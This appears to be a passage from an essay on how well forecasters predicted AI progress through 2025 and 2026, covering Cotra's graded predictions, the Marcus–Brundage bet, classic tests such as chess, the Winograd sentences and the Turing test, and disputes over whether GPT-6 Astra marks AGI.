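The coding forecast missed because of faulty problems in the test, which had little to do with AI progress. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. Respondents to another survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes, expected 88% by the end of the year, when the best score was 81%. Both forecasts were probably above the highest score that a model could fairly earn.

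Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of time horizons also proved too low in 2026, had similar results for 2025. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Gary Marcus, a skeptic, did better that year. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct.

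### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder version of five kinds of task. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier version by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She graded all ten predictions on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Kind of task | 80% item | Status in August | 20% item | Status in August |
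|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a complex card game | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story with two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not achieved |
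| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten items should fall by the end of the year, four from the easier group and one from the harder. By mid-August, three of the easier items had fallen or probably had, and arguably one of the harder ones had too. That fits her forecast well, with four and a half months remaining.

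Some of the forecasts were easy to grade. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished a later version in June in about 50 hours. In July, several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, solving even its hardest problem.

Other items required more judgment. Claude Fable judged that AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer but marked the item unclear. On the mathematics paper item, AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain such results well enough to write the paper by itself. She considered the prediction beaten "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

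The standard for Slay the Spire 2 also changed. In January it was a top player's win rate, with some time for the AI to learn the game. In August it was the win rate of a top player who had practiced for 50 hours. The change didn't affect the grade, because even agents with a harness built for the game won only six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. It might have affected the grade of a more successful system.

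Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, games and game design were somewhat ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. One of her numerical forecasts gives a similar result. In January she expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. It reached 174 in November, a gain of 20 points, which is a third more than the 15 she had forecast. Epoch AI changed its method between the two dates, but this had little effect on the comparison.

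Other forecasters were also too cautious in 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel surveyed in the spring expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach three to four hours by December. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

### Tasks that are easy to specify

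Cotra warns against reading too much into her results. She chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. An Olympiad problem, for example, fits in a paragraph and has an answer that graders can check, which also makes it easy to use in training.

A wedding is much harder to specify. The couple may not know what they want until they see a venue, and a good planner has to notice that two uncles shouldn't share a table. Cotra thinks poor reliability and judgment would badly hurt AI agents' performance on a project of this size. She adds that she would have heard about it if an AI had planned an entire wedding.

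Almost any dated list favors tasks that are easy to describe and grade, because a forecast that nobody can grade is of little use. The survey tasks that AI mastered early, such as writing code to a specification, were mostly easy to describe. AI can therefore master the tasks on a list sooner than the wider set of skills the list is supposed to represent. Laundry is an exception, since it takes one sentence to describe and is still hard for robots.

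A forecaster could test for this bias by asking a second group to rate how precisely each task is specified before anyone makes a prediction. If AI systems then completed the precisely specified tasks earlier than forecast and the vague ones on time or late, the early successes would be weaker evidence of progress toward AGI. Cotra's list has only ten items, which is too few for this test.

### Khoja's forecast of a 95% AGI Score

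In October 2025, Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, made a forecast for a whole checklist. He gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to his essay with Hiscott saying that newer models had made him more confident in these dates.

The past scores fit his forecast surprisingly well. The AGI Score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, a model would reach 95% around September 2028. But this projection uses only two scores, and the remaining points may be harder to gain.

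A zero for long-term memory storage would also rule out a score above 95%, as would GPT-5's mark for speed, which would limit an otherwise perfect model to 93%. Khoja's forecast therefore requires at least half marks in every ability, including speed, which depends partly on hardware. If the ten abilities were independent, a 50% chance that all of them will be ready by the end of 2028 would imply a chance of about 93% for each. The individual chances could be somewhat lower because abilities tend to improve together.

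Some results since then support Khoja and Hiscott's view that ordinary research would close most of the gaps. High scores on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, for example, suggest progress on the kinds of reasoning where GPT-5 lost points. The gains at Epoch AI's board game are harder to count as progress on memory, because a strict grader might not give credit for notes and summaries.

Newer models have no official scores, so nobody can yet say how many of the remaining 38 points the models of 2026 have gained. The quickest way to check whether the forecast is on track would be to give a current model the nine memory tests. If it earned half the points on those tests under a strict grader, the obstacle Khoja considered most uncertain would no longer rule out a score of 95%.

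## Whether passing the items meant what people expected

A forecaster can correctly predict when a system will reach a milestone and still be wrong about what else the system will be able to do at that point. Machines have now won at chess, interpreted the Winograd sentences and passed the Turing test, all of which respected researchers once argued only a machine with general intelligence could do.

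### Chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that people generally thought skillful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to discuss poetry.

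In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, though it could do nothing but play chess. It worked mainly by search. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, involves about 35⁶ positions, or 1.8 billion. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million a second, so this would take about nine seconds. It also abandoned a line of play as soon as it found a reply that made that line worse than one it already had. At best, this shortcut lets a program look twice as far ahead for about twice the work. Deep Blue then scored the position at the end of each line using thousands of features, such as king safety. Its engineers had adjusted these features with help from grandmasters.

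Shannon and Hofstadter were right that people need judgment to play chess well, since a person can examine only a few positions a second. But Hofstadter wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same kind of judgment. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so fast search could replace much of that judgment. Even in people, skill at chess is an imperfect sign of other abilities. Musser notes that some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still play chess.

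### The Winograd sentences

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of short questions about pronouns. It is named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 wrote a pair of sentences about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit. In one version they refuse because "they feared violence," and in the other because "they advocated violence." The word "they" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second.

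Grammar can't settle the question, because the two sentences have the same structure. Levesque also wanted test writers to avoid sentences that a program could solve by checking which words often appear together. He concluded that a system would need to know something about the world, in this case about councils and protests.

By 2019 the best language models answered about 90% of such questions correctly. They had first learned to predict missing words in huge amounts of text, then trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences. GPT-3, released in 2020, scored almost as well without the extra training. Some of the sentences contained clues that gave away the answer, but it was more surprising how much a model could learn about the world from patterns in text.

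Even if passing a test of common sense shows some common sense, a system that passes can still lack other parts of it. In 2020 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was dead.

### The Turing test

Turing chose typed conversation because an interrogator could raise almost any subject, from sonnets to arithmetic, and a machine would have to be competent at all of them to answer convincingly. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

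In March 2025, judges each talked with a model and a person for five minutes and had to say which was the person. When the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, they chose it 73% of the time. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which summarizes an essay from *Nature*, adds that they chose it more often than the actual people. This follows from the 73% figure, since they chose the real person the other 27% of the time.

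A perfect imitation would score 50%, so GPT-4.5's score of 73% means it fit the judges' idea of a person better than people did. The experimenters had told it to play a shy young person who used slang, and without those instructions it scored 36%. The model had the same knowledge both times, so much of its success came from the persona.

Turing's argument depends on interrogators using their freedom to ask about anything. In five minutes, judges who often made small talk could check very little. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that a stricter version is much harder to pass reliably because adversarial judges can look for a machine's weak points. Turing's argument may still hold for a long test with expert judges. But to pass such a test, a model would also have to hide its strengths, since no human can answer difficult questions about chemistry, law and Icelandic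 grammar within seconds.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes a similar argument about language. He told Musser that it is "AGI-complete," meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world, and models can do many things nobody directly trained them to do. This argument has held up better than Hofstadter's, since language models are far more general than Deep Blue. But "complete" is too strong, because GPT-5 had mastered language and still scored zero for storing long-term memories.

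### Requiring several items at once

A list that requires one system to pass several different tests blocks most narrow routes. Deep Blue's search would have been no help with pronouns. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted a list of this kind on the forecasting site Metaculus. A "weakly general" system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a typed Turing test comparable to the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
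- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms of its first level, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, so four separate programs that share a menu would not qualify.

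Requiring all four conditions together makes the test harder to pass by narrow methods. In 2018 OpenAI built a program that found all 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't have read an SAT question. If there is a 30% chance that somebody finds a narrow route to each condition, and the conditions are independent, the chance of finding narrow routes to all four is less than 1%.

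The same multiplication can work against a general system. A general system with a 95% chance of meeting each of three conditions has an 86% chance of meeting all three. If it has only a 30% chance of meeting a fourth, its overall chance falls to 26%, so the result depends mostly on that condition.

The Metaculus question may have reached that point. It was still open in late October 2025, when its forecasters estimated a date of October 17, 2027. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, considered three of the four conditions met. In his view, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

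Those are three different models, and the question requires a single model. Some of the passes are also doubtful. GPT-3's best result on the original Winograd sentences was 89.7%, just under the pass mark, and a five-minute chat with ordinary judges is easier than a contest against experts. A model that knows all the mathematics could still be ineligible if its training data included too many SAT exams. That limit may be the hardest part to verify, because models train on much of the internet and companies rarely disclose exactly what they used.

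The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is an odd obstacle for the systems of late 2026, which have matched people at ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Those games wait for the player to move, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to time jumps over a rolling skull. A language model that takes a second to respond might understand the room and still hit the skull, unless the testers slowed the game down.

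Forecasters didn't expect a system that passed this list to match human abilities in general. In October 2025, their estimate for a stricter Metaculus question, about the first "general" AI system, was June 2033, more than five years after their estimate for this list.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on a longer list of ten tasks. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. He wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning. Marcus added that nobody should infer his beliefs from the odds.

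The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who have broad discretion. The judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The list leaves out physical tasks, partly so that the result doesn't depend on advances in hardware.

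| Task | Evidence in favor by late 2026 | What is still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh | No clear public result | Whether a model can do this for a whole film |
| Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | A whole novel fits in a context window | Reliable understanding of what the text implies |
| Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Some models now rarely guess | Accuracy and good prose together |
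| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Top scores on ARC Prize's games | Games that need fast reactions |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can check citations against a database | Quality of the argument |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | Models have done months' worth of programming | The code was often poor |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | A disputed prize-winning novel | Who wrote it, and with how much help |
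| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | No clear public result | Quality over a whole script |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Solutions to famous mathematical problems | People chose the problems |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | GPT-6 Astra has done this for a very hard proof | A perfect score on 20 papers from different fields |

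In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on September 3 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may be true if success means passing a formal trial, but the bet is about feasibility, and the proof task looks feasible. Its rules are also easier than they first appear, because after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in computer libraries, or that can be traced back to them with a little extra reading.

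Small error rates add up in the obituary task. A model that gets each fact right 99% of the time would still make at least one mistake in about a third of obituaries with 40 facts.

### Judging books and discoveries

Literary prizes are poor evidence on the Pulitzer task. *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (Cordingley, 2026) describes the dispute over *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by Thélyson Orélien about a Haitian's journey to Canada. The novel sold about 35,000 copies and won the Fnac novel prize. In September 2026, the Goncourt Academy dropped it from contention for France's leading literary prize after an anonymous account, citing the AI detector Pangram, claimed that AI had written almost all of it. Orélien denies using AI.

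If Orélien is right, the novel is not evidence of what AI can write. Even if the accusation is right and AI prose impressed a prize jury and many critics, the judges of the bet would still need to know how much a person had planned, selected and revised.

Prizes that allow AI raise the same question. *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that three of the four general-division winners of Japan's Hoshi award in 2026 had used AI. One of the three apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra called AI agents' writing poor.

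The evidence on the discovery task is stronger. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. GPT-6 Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The problem is one of the most famous in mathematics, but the judges would have to decide whether solving it is a "scientific" discovery and whether it shifts a paradigm.

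That decision could settle the bet. Seven of the tasks don't involve a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so a system that did all seven would still be one short. If those seven were certain and each of the other three had an independent 20% chance, Brundage would have a 49% chance of winning, far below the 91% he needs.

A reader told Marcus and Brundage that the three prize-level tasks require substantially more than AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the same complaint and points out that Marcus also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The objection is fair if people treat the bet as a definition of AGI, because almost no human could do eight of the ten tasks. But Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so a system that managed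 six might be general too.

### The February essay in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* identifies the four as two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and quotes their statement that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent."

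They rely on accumulating evidence instead of a single decisive test, which they say is how we judge people. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Evidence required | Met by leading models, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
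| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required |

Few people reach the top tier, so Chen and colleagues don't require it. This avoids the main problem with the Marcus and Brundage list. They also argue that many features of human thought aren't essential to intelligence.

Comparing models with people works less well for untested skills, because an Olympiad medal is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. A system could meet the first two tiers in a series of short, separate sessions without needing to learn anything lasting.

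Chen and colleagues could correctly reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, but that wouldn't help a system meet OpenAI's job-based definition of AGI.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply published within days of the essay, finds faults in the details of the argument but objects more to the question the essay asks. It points out that the essay treats "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" as the same. Someone could accept that a chatbot has general intelligence in the everyday sense without accepting that it is the AGI that companies have promised investors.

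### The September dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that OpenAI made no official declaration and reads Brockman's words as a claim about history, much as people now date the smartphone era from the first smartphone even though it lacked many features of later ones.

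Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar comparison in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They predicted that people would one day see the language models of that time as the first true AGI, just as they now see ENIAC, a machine from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, but engineers could program it to do many kinds of calculation. Such comparisons may turn out to be right, but they depend on how people will look back on this period, which nobody can check in 2026.

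On September 6, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data center in Texas, who had called the town where it is located "the birthplace of AGI." Huang also wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. Kahn (2026) reported the first in March, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, and TechSpot (2026) says Huang pointed at the time to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If the March announcement was right, Astra can't have brought about AGI.

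Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on general AI, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have never agreed on one. It therefore compared Astra's results with a long series of proposed tests, including Turing's, the Marcus and Brundage tasks and the DeepMind levels, and published the comparison on September 10.

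Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some older tests, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes solution, which a different model had produced.

One of the older proposals, the Lovelace Test, has a problem much like the one Deep Blue exposed. A machine passes if it produces something its designers can't explain from its design. The test assumes designers understand their machines well enough to explain ordinary output. Nobody can explain in detail how a large language model produces most of its sentences, so almost anything it writes might pass.

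Marcus was more positive about Astra than his reply to Huang might suggest. He had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when ARC Prize found Astra building them. But he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks outside games, and wanted to see it try the ten tasks in his bet.

Two pioneers of AGI research were also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power for simple questions.

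Bach's first point is strong, because models still train on far more text than any person reads. The second is less clear, because Planned Obsolescence estimates that Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game with much less computation than a ten-year-old's brain would use to learn it.
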